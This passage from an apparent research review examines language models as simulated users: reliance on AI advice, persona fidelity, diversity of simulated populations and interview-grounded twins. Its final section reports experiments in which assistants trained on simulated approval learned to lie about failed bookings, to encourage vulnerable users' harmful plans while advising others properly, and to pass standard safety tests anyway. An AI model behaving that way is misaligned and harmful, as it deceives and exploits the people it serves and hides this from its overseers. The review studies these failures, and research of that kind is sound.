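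A fourth experiment, with GPT-5 and adults recruited online, suggests that trust starts high. When the assistant disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% of people switched, compared with 50% of those who talked to a human adviser. The rate was 90% after GPT-5 had given four correct pieces of advice, and 55% after only half of its advice had been correct. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly lose trust in these assistants and seldom gain it. The claim that they seldom gain it is less secure, because most of the advice in the first conversations happened to be correct and was therefore easier to defend. In first conversations where the advice was as likely to be wrong as right, the rate was 74%, which leaves more room for a gain.

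People can also doubt a claim without doubting its source. In the early conversations of the third experiment, students without feedback switched 81% of the time when the assistant argued for a correct answer and 48% of the time when it argued for a wrong one, so they evidently recognized that some of the arguments were bad. Yet by the fifth conversation they relied on the always-wrong assistant at least as much as on the always-right one.

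Students' stated trust in the assistant did not match how much they relied on it. In the first experiment, they rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The always-wrong assistant averaged 2.5, although 61% of the students who rated it had just taken its advice. In the second experiment, students judged that the always-wrong assistant had made more errors than the always-right one, but they relied on both equally.

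Students might have switched answers because they relied on the assistant or because its arguments convinced them. Jones and colleagues partly separated the two by showing some students in the third experiment only a one-line hint that named an answer. When students received feedback, 25% switched after a record of correct hints and 6% after a record of wrong ones, so a track record matters even without arguments. The students earned nothing for being right, and all five conversations took place in one session. People with money or health at stake might learn faster.

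### Do simulated users rely on the same answers?

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Rel-A.I.*, removed the argument from the task. In one of their experiments, 50 people played a trivia game with an AI agent. They saw a question and only the beginning of the agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's...", and chose either to rely on the answer or to look it up themselves later. They earned points for relying on a correct answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking it up. The experiment measured how often people relied on the agent for each combination of five subjects and three levels of certainty in the wording, which gave 15 rates.

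Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tried to reproduce these rates with language models as the player. They measured the probability that each of four models gave to relying on an answer and to looking it up instead, and swapped the order of the two options to cancel any preference for the first. The table shows how often people and two of the models relied on answers with the most certain wording.

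| Subject | People | Mistral Small | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics | 90.1% | 43.2% | 55.2% |
| Abstract algebra | 87.0% | 36.4% | 62.8% |
| Philosophy | 89.1% | 52.6% | 13.1% |
| World religion | 83.9% | 49.1% | 42.7% |
| Law | 83.3% | 33.4% | 1.8% |

Mistral Small came closest to people among these four models, but its reliance rates still differed from theirs by 22.5 percentage points on average. About two thirds of that error came from the most confident wording. Averaged over the subjects, people relied on 87% of confident answers, 54% of moderately confident ones and 9% of hesitant ones, while Mistral Small relied on 43%, 33% and 11%. Its reliance increased with the confidence of the wording, but by much less than people's did.

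A researcher might accept a simulator that gets the levels of reliance wrong if it gets the differences between subjects right, since those differences show where people are most likely to rely on an assistant too much. When answers were worded confidently, people relied on philosophy answers 5.8 points more often than on law answers. For Mistral Small, the difference was about 19 points, an error of 13. Its average error over all 30 comparisons of this kind was 8.3 points.

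Two groups of 50 people would differ from each other by about 3.5 points on the same measure. Wang and Hu did not recruit a second group, so this figure is calculated from the published rates and assumes that every decision was independent. Guessing that reliance does not vary by subject gives an error of 4.6 points, which is smaller than the error of the best of these models.

Smaller models, which had to state their choice in words, erred in opposite directions. Qwen 2.5 0.5B never relied on an answer. Phi 3.5 mini relied on 66% to 93% of the hesitant answers, depending on the subject, while people relied on at most 15%. Wang and Hu then gave the small models eight personas that differed in traits such as how often the person checks answers. For Phi, this reduced the error in reliance rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points, below even Mistral Small's, but raised the error in subject differences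 from 10.3 to 17.2. Tuning the personas to match overall reliance could therefore make the simulator worse at showing where people rely too much.

The study tested only open models from 2024, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and current models may do better. The human rates come from a single experiment, and nobody has released the individual decisions behind them, so Wang and Hu had to guess which wording went with which question and couldn't compare the variation between simulated users with the variation between people. The differences between subjects were also small in the human data. Wang and Hu estimate that only eight of the 30 are clearly different from zero, all between a mathematical subject and one of the others.

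Every simulated decision also started a new conversation, so the simulated players had no history from which to gain or lose trust. History does affect how people play this game. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found in another of their experiments that people relied less on a moderately confident answer when the agent usually sounded certain than when it usually sounded unsure.

Running simulated students through the five conversations that Jones and colleagues used would test change over time, and the results could be compared with those of the real students. But a capable model knows much of the physics. It could recognise the assistant's errors on its own, as GPT-6 Luna did in Huang's study of pushback, and stop relying on the assistant without any feedback. The real students failed to do this. A fair test would need simulated students who know only as much physics as the real ones.

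### Patience with a bad shopping assistant

In *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, 897 paid participants shopped for clothes and shoes with an AI assistant. To study patience, the researchers made the assistant deliberately bad in about a fifth of the 4,146 conversations. They prompted it to misread keywords subtly, dwell on the least important requirement and insert fun facts, and they also degraded its product search. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and marked how they had felt at every turn.

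Satisfaction averaged 0.38 with the good assistant and 0.23 with the bad one, where 1 would mean that everyone had ticked the box. Frustration averaged 0.06 with the good assistant and 0.16 with the bad one. Most people did not report frustration even with an assistant designed to annoy them, so a realistic simulated user would get frustrated in some conversations but not all. Most conversations with either assistant ended within three turns, and those with the bad assistant ended slightly sooner.

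Meshi and colleagues used these data for what they call counterfactual validation, which tests whether a simulator reacts properly to an assistant unlike any in the data it was built from. They built simulators using only conversations with the good assistant, had them talk to the bad one, and compared the results with how real shoppers behaved with the bad assistant.

The study compared three simulators, all based on Google's Gemini models. The prompted simulator had only instructions, including one to quit if overly annoyed. The example-fed simulator also received, at each turn, the three real conversations most similar to the current one. The third simulator was fine-tuned. The table gives the distance between simulated and real shoppers with the bad assistant, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap.

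| Behaviour | Prompted | Example-fed | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Number of words | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Turns with a question | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Criticising a product | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Rejecting a recommendation | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Greeting or thanking | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The example-fed simulator was closer to people than the prompted one on ten of 11 such measures, and the fine-tuned simulator was closer than the prompted one on nine. The fine-tuned simulator was closer than the example-fed one on eight, although the paper's text attributes that lead to the example-fed one. In a separate article on the same project, Meshi and Goldman (2026) describe the prompted simulator as "unnaturally polite and patient" with the bad assistant, even though it had been told to quit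 when annoyed.

Even the fine-tuned simulator did badly on the number of turns, the table's most direct measure of patience. By comparison, two random groups of real shoppers, both with the good assistant, were only 0.03 apart. A trained detector also recognised nearly every conversation from all three types of simulator as simulated.

A small distance doesn't prove that a simulator reacted to the bad assistant, because real shoppers changed some of their behaviour only modestly. For example, their acceptance of recommendations fell by 10.8%, which was not statistically significant. A simulator that merely copied how people treat the good assistant could therefore still come close to their behaviour with the bad one. A possible sign of this problem is that the fine-tuned simulator trained only on the good assistant matched people's behaviour with the bad one more closely, on eight of the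 11 measures, than a version trained on conversations with both.

The change in a simulator's behaviour from one assistant to the other is better evidence. Meshi and colleagues report that both simulators built on human data changed in the right direction, accepting fewer recommendations, asking for more clarification and showing more frustration. But a language model judged the frustration by reading the conversations, and its judgements correlated only weakly with real shoppers' own reports (a rank correlation of 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement). Human readers did no better, at 0.12, though they agreed much more with the language model (0.49). The test can therefore show that a simulated shopper sounds frustrated to a reader, but much of real shoppers' frustration apparently didn't show in what they wrote.

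### Rational trust and human trust

A simulated user could also be unrealistic by trusting too sensibly. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested whether language models know when to rely on an imperfect partner. Their benchmark has 324 scenarios, each with three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, check the result or help the partner improve. The rules state how likely the partner is to fail and what every action and failure costs, so a program can calculate the best choice:

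expected cost of an action = its expected cost now + the expected cost of the best decisions afterwards

The second term includes the value of learning about the partner. In one scenario, a planner can follow one adviser's route or reserve the routes of two advisers. Reserving both has a slightly lower expected cost for the first decision, 1.837 compared with 1.860. But the planner then learns only whether at least one route worked, whereas following one adviser shows whether that adviser was right. Over all three decisions, starting with one adviser has a cost of 8.681, compared with 9.282 for starting with both. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each chose to reserve both routes, the option with the lower initial cost.

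GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 scenarios, or 96.9%. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%. Sol's score shows that a language model can calculate almost perfectly how far to rely on a partner when it knows the rules. But no people took the test and the models were not simulating people, so we can't conclude that Sol would rely on a partner as a person does.

The experiments with students suggest how large the difference could be. Suppose a student starts by considering every level of assistant reliability from 0% to 100% equally likely. After four errors in four conversations, Bayes' rule gives only a 1 in 6 chance that the assistant's next answer is correct. With two possible answers, the student should keep their own unless the assistant's argument is very strong, yet 61% of the unsure students switched. A near-optimal simulated user would probably have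 stopped relying on the assistant sooner. Without feedback, equal reliance on good and bad assistants is easier to defend, because a student who can't tell which advice was wrong has little to learn from.

Choosing a model that makes more mistakes would not solve the problem, because its mistakes may differ from people's. In 32 of Chu and Huang's scenarios, the best first move was to buy no check on the partner's work, but Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 of them. In one of these scenarios, an archive team can test a source. The test costs 0.30 and saves an expected 0.046 later, yet every model except Sol bought it. The students who followed a consistently wrong assistant made the opposite mistake by trusting it too much.

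### Do role-playing agents act on the trust they profess?

The simplest way to monitor a simulated user's trust would be to ask for a rating, but this works only if the rating predicts what the simulated user does next. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) studied a related kind of consistency with the Trust Game, an economic experiment. The first player receives $10 and may send any part of it to a second player. The amount sent is tripled, and the second player decides how much to return. Sending more money shows more trust.

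Mannekote and colleagues asked three language models how traits such as age, education and openness affect people's trust or the amount they send. They then had the same models play the first player as 50 different personas. Across nine traits, the median rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of the groups ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and the wording of the question. A correlation of 1 would mean the orders matched exactly. All three models correctly predicted how openness would affect their personas. For education the correlations were all negative, between −0.10 and −0.60, so the actual order tended to be the reverse of the one predicted.

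The models also had to forecast how much they would send in later rounds to a partner who always returned $1, $3 or $5. In most cases the forecasts were worse for more distant rounds, even though the partner's behaviour was fixed and known.

Putting a model's own predictions into its role-playing prompt helped in some cases. It raised the correlation from 0.50 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 70B, but lowered it from 0.40 to about 0 for Gemma 2 27B. When the researchers supplied altered beliefs instead, the models' behaviour usually didn't match them well. So a designer who writes "you distrust this assistant" into a prompt can't assume the simulated user will act that way.

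This evidence is indirect because the models predicted how personas would behave and did not rate their own trust in an assistant. The models are also older, and Mannekote and colleagues suggest that models that reason at length before answering may be more consistent. But people are not perfectly consistent either, like the students who rated an assistant as unreliable after taking its advice, so a realistic simulated user would have to follow advice from assistants it rates poorly about as often as people do.

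## Are simulated users too much alike?

Simulated users usually differ less from one another than real people do. Basing them on detailed interviews with real individuals reduces this uniformity in surveys, but the main evidence for that doesn't cover conversations with an assistant. The closest comparison with a preference vector comes from *PRISM-X*, a 2026 experiment by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues. It represents the same people both by a short vector learned from their ratings and by a language model that plays them.

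### Ten weights for each person

In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated language models' replies for the PRISM collection. Almost two years later, 530 of them returned and compared four versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models, without knowing which was which. They talked with all four assistants about a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing.

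| Assistant | What it used | Preferred after one reply | Rating (0–100) compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | No PRISM data | 22.0% | – |
| Prompted | A written description of the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Pooled | Training on all PRISM ratings together | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Personal | The same ratings, plus a vector for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |

The personal assistant describes person i with ten weights, w₁ to w₁₀. Training also produces ten components, V₁ to V₁₀, which everyone shares. The person's vector is a mixture of them:

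eᵢ = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w₁₀V₁₀

The mixture eᵢ is ten lists of numbers like those that represent tokens inside a language model, and the program places them before the prompt as if they were extra tokens. Training sets these numbers directly, so the lists don't correspond to any words. If one component encouraged warmth and another brevity, someone who had rated short, warm replies highly would have large weights on both.

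Training uses pairs of replies to the same message, one of which the person preferred. It adjusts the weights, the components and the model itself to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. Half of each pair's contribution to training uses the person's own vector, and the other half uses a generic vector that the assistant can use for strangers. The weights change which words the assistant is likely to write, whereas the vector p in a recommender scores items. The weights stay fixed during a conversation, and there is no rule for how they drift.

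The personal vectors improved ratings by only about 1.5 points over pooled training, which had already achieved three quarters of the gain. Part of that lead came from length, since people preferred longer replies, and adjusting for length reduces it to 0.7 points. When participants ranked the assistants after full conversations, the difference between personal vectors and pooled training could have been due to chance.

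This doesn't show that people want nearly the same things. The pooled assistant can often predict from the question alone what kind of answer its writer would like. PRISM also has only about 45 ratings per person, which is not much for learning individual tastes. A change in tastes is a less likely explanation, since 92% of participants agreed that what they wrote in 2023 about how an AI should behave still represented their preferences.

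### A simulated twin for every participant

Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographic details, a description of their values and their own statement of how an AI should behave. In one version, this simulated twin read the participant's four real conversations and ranked the assistants. In the other, the twin received only the broad topic, talked with the four assistants itself and ranked them.

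As a group, the twins ranked the assistants much as people did. The correlation between the assistants' estimated popularity with twins and with people was 0.99 when the twins read real conversations and 0.98 when they had their own conversations. Twins that had their own conversations ranked the assistants in the same order as people did, while those that read real ones swapped the personal and pooled assistants. A correlation across only four assistants is weak evidence of accuracy, but a developer who only wanted to know whether fine-tuning helped would have got the right answer from the twins.

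The twins were much worse at predicting individuals. Four assistants form six pairs. Rank agreement is the number of pairs that twin and participant put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by six. A twin that gets four pairs right and two wrong scores (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33.

| Source of the ranking | Rank agreement | Favourite correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 25% |
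| Twin, from its own conversations | 0.11 | 32% |
| Twin, from the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 40% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 69% |

The last row compares each participant's ranking with the ratings they gave in the same sitting. This is a demanding standard, since people would probably agree with themselves less after a few weeks. But the twins also do badly by an easier one. Going by the odds the study reports, the personal assistant was people's favourite about a third of the time, so someone who always guessed it would have been right about as often as the twins that held their own conversations.

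One cause is the twins' strong bias toward whichever assistant came first in the prompt. Twins that held their own conversations ranked the first assistant best in 45% of trials and the last in 7%, compared with 24% and 29% for people. The order was random in every trial, so this bias averages out over nearly 2,000 trials, but it can determine the ranking in a single one. This helps explain why the twins ranked the assistants correctly overall but predicted individual tastes poorly. Differences in topic between the twins' and participants' conversations seem to matter less, because starting the twin's conversations with the participant's real opening message didn't improve its accuracy.

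### Narrow topics and mutual flattery

When the twins could choose their own subjects, they favoured familiar policy debates such as universal basic income, remote work and work–life balance. Only real users raised abortion, immigration to the UK, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict or events more recent than GPT-4o's training data.

Kirk and colleagues measured variety by converting each user's messages into a list of numbers that reflects their meaning, then computing the distance between every pair of users who had discussed the same broad topic. Distances between twins were so much smaller than those between people that the two distributions hardly overlapped. The difference was largest for emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied most.

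Another language model, GPT-5.4, scored the users' side of each conversation from 1 to 10.

| Trait | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy towards the assistant | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating the assistant as a social partner | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Disclosing personal information | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Repeating details of one's own profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| Natural writing | 7.28 | 2.27 |

The twins wrote unnaturally even though their prompt asked for a casual tone and at most 50 words per message. They also tended to repeat their profiles, which can make a group look more diverse than it is. For example, a twin that mentions being a retired Chilean teacher looks different from the next one, even if both then praise the assistant in the same way.

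The study also tested whether flattery from one side leads to more from the other, and found mutual escalation only in conversations with real users. It estimated how each message's sycophancy depended on the other side's preceding message and on the writer's own earlier score. With real users, one extra point of sycophancy from the assistant went with 0.06 more points in the user's next message, and one extra point from the user went with 0.15 more in the assistant's reply. With twins, the assistant's effect on the twin was the same, but one extra point from the twin went with 0.08 fewer points in the assistant's reply.

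The reversal is in how the same assistants responded to real users and to the twins. This may be because 90% of real users had the lowest possible sycophancy score, while the twins started praising the assistant after its first reply. An assistant may react differently to a reserved person who warms up slightly than to an enthusiast who becomes more enthusiastic. These are associations from ordinary conversations, in which nobody randomly varied the users' flattery.

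GPT-4o is an old model, and the study used a basic prompt at a low temperature, so a stronger simulator might do better on all these measures. But comparisons of whole populations of simulated users show that newer models have not solved the problem.

### Measuring the gap between two populations

Mehri and colleagues compared 24 simulators on writing as well as coding tasks. For each task, they took 5,000 real conversations from WildChat and gave every simulator those users' goals. Any remaining difference therefore lies in how the users pursued their goals.

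A language model described each user under six headings, including how they make requests, react to answers and give background information. A second model turned the descriptions into lists of numbers, and a clustering program sorted these into 500 groups of similar behaviour. If P is the share of real users in a cluster, Q the share of simulated users and M the average of the two, the gap is

½ × sum of P log(P/M) + ½ × sum of Q log(Q/M)

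where each sum runs over all the clusters. Suppose there were only two clusters, terse users and chatty users. If real users were split equally between them and 90% of simulated users were chatty, the gap would be 0.10 with natural logarithms. If the simulated users were split equally too, it would be 0.

People can tell the clusters apart. Fifteen people read sets of three descriptions, two from the same cluster, and picked the odd one out 87% of the time. The table gives the gap for some of the simulators and for mixtures of two, where one of the pair is picked at random to play the user in each conversation.

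| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.297 | 0.545 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b | 0.251 | 0.401 |
| Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.346 | 0.572 |

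Every simulator's gap was larger on writing than on coding, while the two groups of real users were close to each other on both. UserLM-8b did best on writing, although its training data overlapped with the conversations in the test.

Mixing two simulators helps when each shows some behaviour that the other lacks. By the formula, a mixture's gap can't exceed the average of the two separate gaps as long as the clusters stay the same, so a mixture should be judged against the better simulator. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 beat the better of the two on both tasks, but only by 0.020 and 0.007. Mixing Gemma with Claude Haiku, which behaved much like it, was worse than using Gemma alone. No mixture can supply a kind of user that neither simulator produces, and many of the simulators were alike, with three in ten comparisons between two simulators giving a gap below 0.10.

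A simulator can miss behaviour that people show or invent behaviour that they rarely show, so a large gap doesn't by itself mean that simulated users are too uniform. Mehri and colleagues measured the two separately and found similar amounts of both for most simulators. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced users who reject a solution or ask for an alternative. It missed terse, businesslike and commanding users, and it invented users who greet the assistant, thank it and say goodbye.

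*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) tests uniformity more directly by comparing how much users differ from one another with how much each user's own behaviour varies. For every simulator tested, simulated users differed less from one another, relative to their own variation, than real people did.

Adding a persona to the prompt doesn't necessarily make a simulated user more realistic. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while prompted simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102. When the prompt replaced "a human user" with a persona suited to the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes, all three prompted models became less realistic in what they revealed about themselves. For GPT-5.2, the distance from real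 users on this measure rose from 58 to 92, where 0 means no difference.

UserLM came closest to real users on most of Liu and colleagues' measures, though its training data again overlapped somewhat with the test. But it didn't reproduce how the emotions people express vary with the subject. Real users expressed sadness more often when they wanted a song or poem than a brand name, and UserLM didn't show this pattern. A simulator can therefore express an emotion as often as real users do overall, but in the wrong conversations.

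### Profiles mined from chat logs

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) also reports that prompted users give uniformly positive feedback in customer-service tests. Designers often try to create variety with written directives, such as "you are an angry customer". In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that models exaggerate these directives. When told that it was extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote only that it was upset. GPT-5 mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with such directives and 514 without them. The same directives can therefore produce mildly varied customers with one model and caricatures with another.

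Zhu and colleagues replaced the adjectives with habits observed in real users. They built 7,275 profiles from WildChat, each with up to 15 commands and examples. One command is to use "hmm" or "ahh" to show hesitation, followed by messages in which the real user did so. The examples show the simulator how far to take the habit.

GPT-4o played 504 of these users in 600 conversations, with and without their profiles. A judge, also GPT-4o, compared each simulated conversation with the real one on five aspects and decided whether they matched.

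| Aspect | Without profile | With profile |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and emotion | 7.2% | 39.0% |
| Writing style | 6.2% | 26.2% |
| Technical knowledge | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| Giving and requesting information | 7.7% | 36.0% |
| Pace and order of the conversation | 6.5% | 32.0% |
| Average | 24.2% | 45.3% |

Technical knowledge inflates both averages because nearly every conversation matched on it anyway. Without it, the profiles raised the average from 7% to 33%, so two thirds of the comparisons still failed.

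Even 33% may be too high, because most profiles drew partly on the conversation they were used to reproduce. Zhu and colleagues removed examples taken from that conversation but kept the commands. Only 70 of the 600 cases had a profile built entirely from the user's other conversations. In 150 cases, no examples remained, and the subjects with more of these cases tended to score lower on writing style.

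A realistic manner can also interfere with a simulated user's goal. Zhu and colleagues assigned the profiles at random to simulated customers in an airline test. One customer was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling, but with a hesitant user's profile, it agreed to cancel at the first suggestion. Another, with a terse user's profile, didn't say which two reservations to cancel, and the assistant cancelled four. Real customers may make such mistakes too, but the profiles came from people who had never booked a flight in the test, so these errors don't show how often real customers would make them.

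### Interviews with a thousand people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that simulated users need not be alike. Its revised version uses the much newer Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views. The participants also completed surveys, personality tests and economic games, and repeated them two weeks later.

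Claude then answered as each person, with different amounts of information in its prompt. The table shows how often its answers matched the person's on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes. The prompts never contained the person's answer to the question being asked.

| Source of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
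| Claude with a short self-description | 59.7% |
| Claude with demographic details | 60.4% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic details were hardly more useful than giving everyone the most common answer. With the interview and survey answers together, Claude reached 92% of people's consistency with themselves. An earlier version of the study became known for an 85% figure, which is also a share of people's own consistency (*Identity from the Outside*, 2026).

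The simulated people also differed more from one another when the simulations used interviews and surveys instead of only demographic details. The spread of their answers rose from 0.70 to 0.87 times the spread of real people's answers. In another test with 200 participants, Park and colleagues compared each simulated person with a generic simulation that had no information about anyone. The demographic version agreed with the generic simulation on 75% of questions and with the real person on 61%. The version with interviews and surveys agreed with the generic simulation on 64% and with the real person on 73%.

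The content of the interviews mattered more than the wording. A bullet-point summary of the interview scored 68.7%, almost as much as the full transcript, and a random fifth of the transcript scored 67.1%. A developer may therefore be able to interview each person for much less than two hours.

These results suggest that the twins in *PRISM-X* may have failed partly because their profiles contained only demographic details and a few sentences of self-description, which is close to the information that helped least in the interview study. The model's age is a weaker explanation, at least for survey answers, because Park and colleagues found that the older GPT-4o, given only demographic details, narrowed the spread of answers much less than Claude Opus 5.5 did.

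Interviews didn't help in economic games with real money, where no prompted version predicted people's choices better than the sample average. According to *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), other survey simulations typically get the direction of an effect right but misjudge its size or make the simulated people too alike.

Differences in survey answers may also fail to carry over into conversation. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (Mooney, Woldense and colleagues, 2025) surveyed simulated people on subjects such as taxes and soft drinks, then had them talk in pairs. A language model scored each pair's final agreement from 1 to 5. With Gemma 3 12B, pairs with the same opinion averaged 3.76 and pairs with opposite opinions averaged 1.90, so opinions did affect the conversations. But opposed pairs agreed 0.20 points more when the prompts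 told both members to hold a firm view. Pairs who both strongly disliked something averaged 2.6, compared with 4.8 for pairs who both strongly liked it.

Mooney and colleagues compared these results with theories of human behavior and had no human conversations to check them against. They also tested only fairly small models, with at most 12 billion parameters. Their results are still a reason to test interview-based simulators in conversations before using them to simulate an assistant's users.

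### How can a text model vary less than ten numbers?

A language model can write vastly more different messages than ten weights can describe, but most of that variety may have nothing to do with who is speaking. Take any measurable behaviour Y, such as the length of a message. Its total variance has two parts:

variance of Y = average variance within each person + variance between people's averages

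Raising the temperature mainly increases the variance within each simulated person. The variance between people increases only if the simulator's prompt distinguishes them and the model's responses reflect those differences.

Two retired nurses of the same age in the same town might give high ratings to different replies, one to short, blunt ones and the other to long, gentle ones. A simulator that receives only their demographic details gets the same prompt for both, so each possible message has the same probability for both nurses. Any difference between the two simulated nurses is due to chance. Vectors fitted separately to each nurse's ratings can distinguish them, because no single set of weights predicts both nurses' choices well.

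A detailed description of each nurse would remove this limit, but a prompted model may still treat the two descriptions alike. Prompting doesn't compare the model's answers with those of the real nurses, so nothing corrects this mistake. Fitting a vector does check predictions against real ratings, so if two people rate things differently but have the same vector, training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Assistant training may make the problem worse by favouring one agreeable manner. In a preliminary test by Mehri and colleagues, a small base model came closer to real users on writing tasks than its assistant version did.

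*PRISM-X* doesn't show that its vectors varied more than its twins. The vectors controlled an assistant rather than a simulated user, and their small benefit suggests that they captured only a little of what distinguishes the participants. They also contain only what ratings of replies reveal about a person, which leaves out, for example, which controversial subject the person would bring up.

Fitting a model to real people doesn't guarantee variety either. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on some participants' answers and tested it on others. It reached 75.2% on the social survey when given interviews and survey answers, but only 62.2% when given demographic details. In the economic games, where even the interviews were little help in predicting what a person would do, the fine-tuned model gave nearly everyone the same answer. Because guesses near the middle are rarely far off,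 its average error was still smaller than that of any prompted version.

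## Can simulated users reveal an assistant's harmful influence?

Simulated users can show that an assistant will treat a certain kind of person harmfully. They are much weaker evidence of how many such people exist or how the assistant would change their beliefs. Simulated users also tend to be alike, so an ordinary group of them can miss harm that affects only a few people. Researchers who study such harm therefore usually create simulated vulnerable users by hand.

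### Training an assistant on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained assistants to win approval from simulated users. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all of their tests. In one of four settings, the model acted as a therapy chatbot. It received notes about a user and one message, for example about a gambling habit, and wrote a reply.

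Another copy of the model then estimated how the user would rate the reply from 1 to 10. The training program used the top-scoring sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones. It adjusted the assistant to reply more like the good examples, then repeated the process with the new version.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that selling medicine from her workplace was only a temporary loan. In a setting where the booking tool always failed, the assistant learned to claim it had made the booking. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family developed similar behaviour.

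At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that most users rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while advising everyone else properly.

Suppose, for example, that an honest reply earns 8 points from an ordinary user and 2 from a vulnerable one, while a harmful reply earns 2 from the ordinary user and 9 from the vulnerable one. If 2% of users are vulnerable, honest replies to everyone average 7.88 points and harmful replies to everyone average 2.14. An assistant that gives honest replies to ordinary users and harmful replies to vulnerable ones averages 8.02. The assistant therefore gains from targeting vulnerable users, however small their share, provided it can recognise them and meets enough of them in training.

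### Who made the users vulnerable?

The researchers wrote the vulnerability into the simulation in two places. In the test about overspending, they told the rating model that a vulnerable user wanted the assistant to approve of the spending and that an ordinary user wanted it to advise against spending. They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write notes about each user, with instructions to make the vulnerable users gullible or too dependent on the assistant. The assistant could read these notes but not the rating prompt.

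The 2% was therefore an assumption of the experiment. The experiment found that optimisation will teach an assistant to exploit a rare weakness if doing so earns reward, and that the clue it uses to identify vulnerable users needn't have anything to do with the weakness. In one version with equal numbers of both groups, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the assistant learned to give harmful replies to users who liked red. In another, both groups had identical notes and opening messages, so the assistant had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

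The experiment can't show how many real people would approve of such replies, and Williams and colleagues argue only that some minority plausibly would. It also reveals little about influence on the user, because each therapy conversation ended with the rating, and the simulated gambler never went on to gamble more or less. In another setting, simulated users decided whether to try something risky, such as smoking. But those who tried it then reported a good experience, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

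Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, did little to reduce the harm but improved scores on standard safety tests. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the booking assistant from lying, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. A therapy chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which contained none of the cues that triggered its harmful replies.

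*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) later extended the idea by studying misalignment in models that compete for the approval of simulated audiences. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) cites a disclosure by OpenAI that year as evidence that learning from real users' feedback can make a model sycophantic.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) includes an experiment whose simulated users are not vulnerable. They praise each answer's clarity or usefulness and accept refusals without objection. This design removes the reward for harmful advice and leaves only steady approval, while Williams and colleagues' experiment could not separate the two. Liu and colleagues found that simulated users in general tend to be more easily satisfied than real users.

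### Delusional language in simulated Reddit users

Some harm may build up over many messages, as in reports of people who developed delusions while using chatbots. American psychiatry's diagnostic manual defines a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change despite conflicting evidence.

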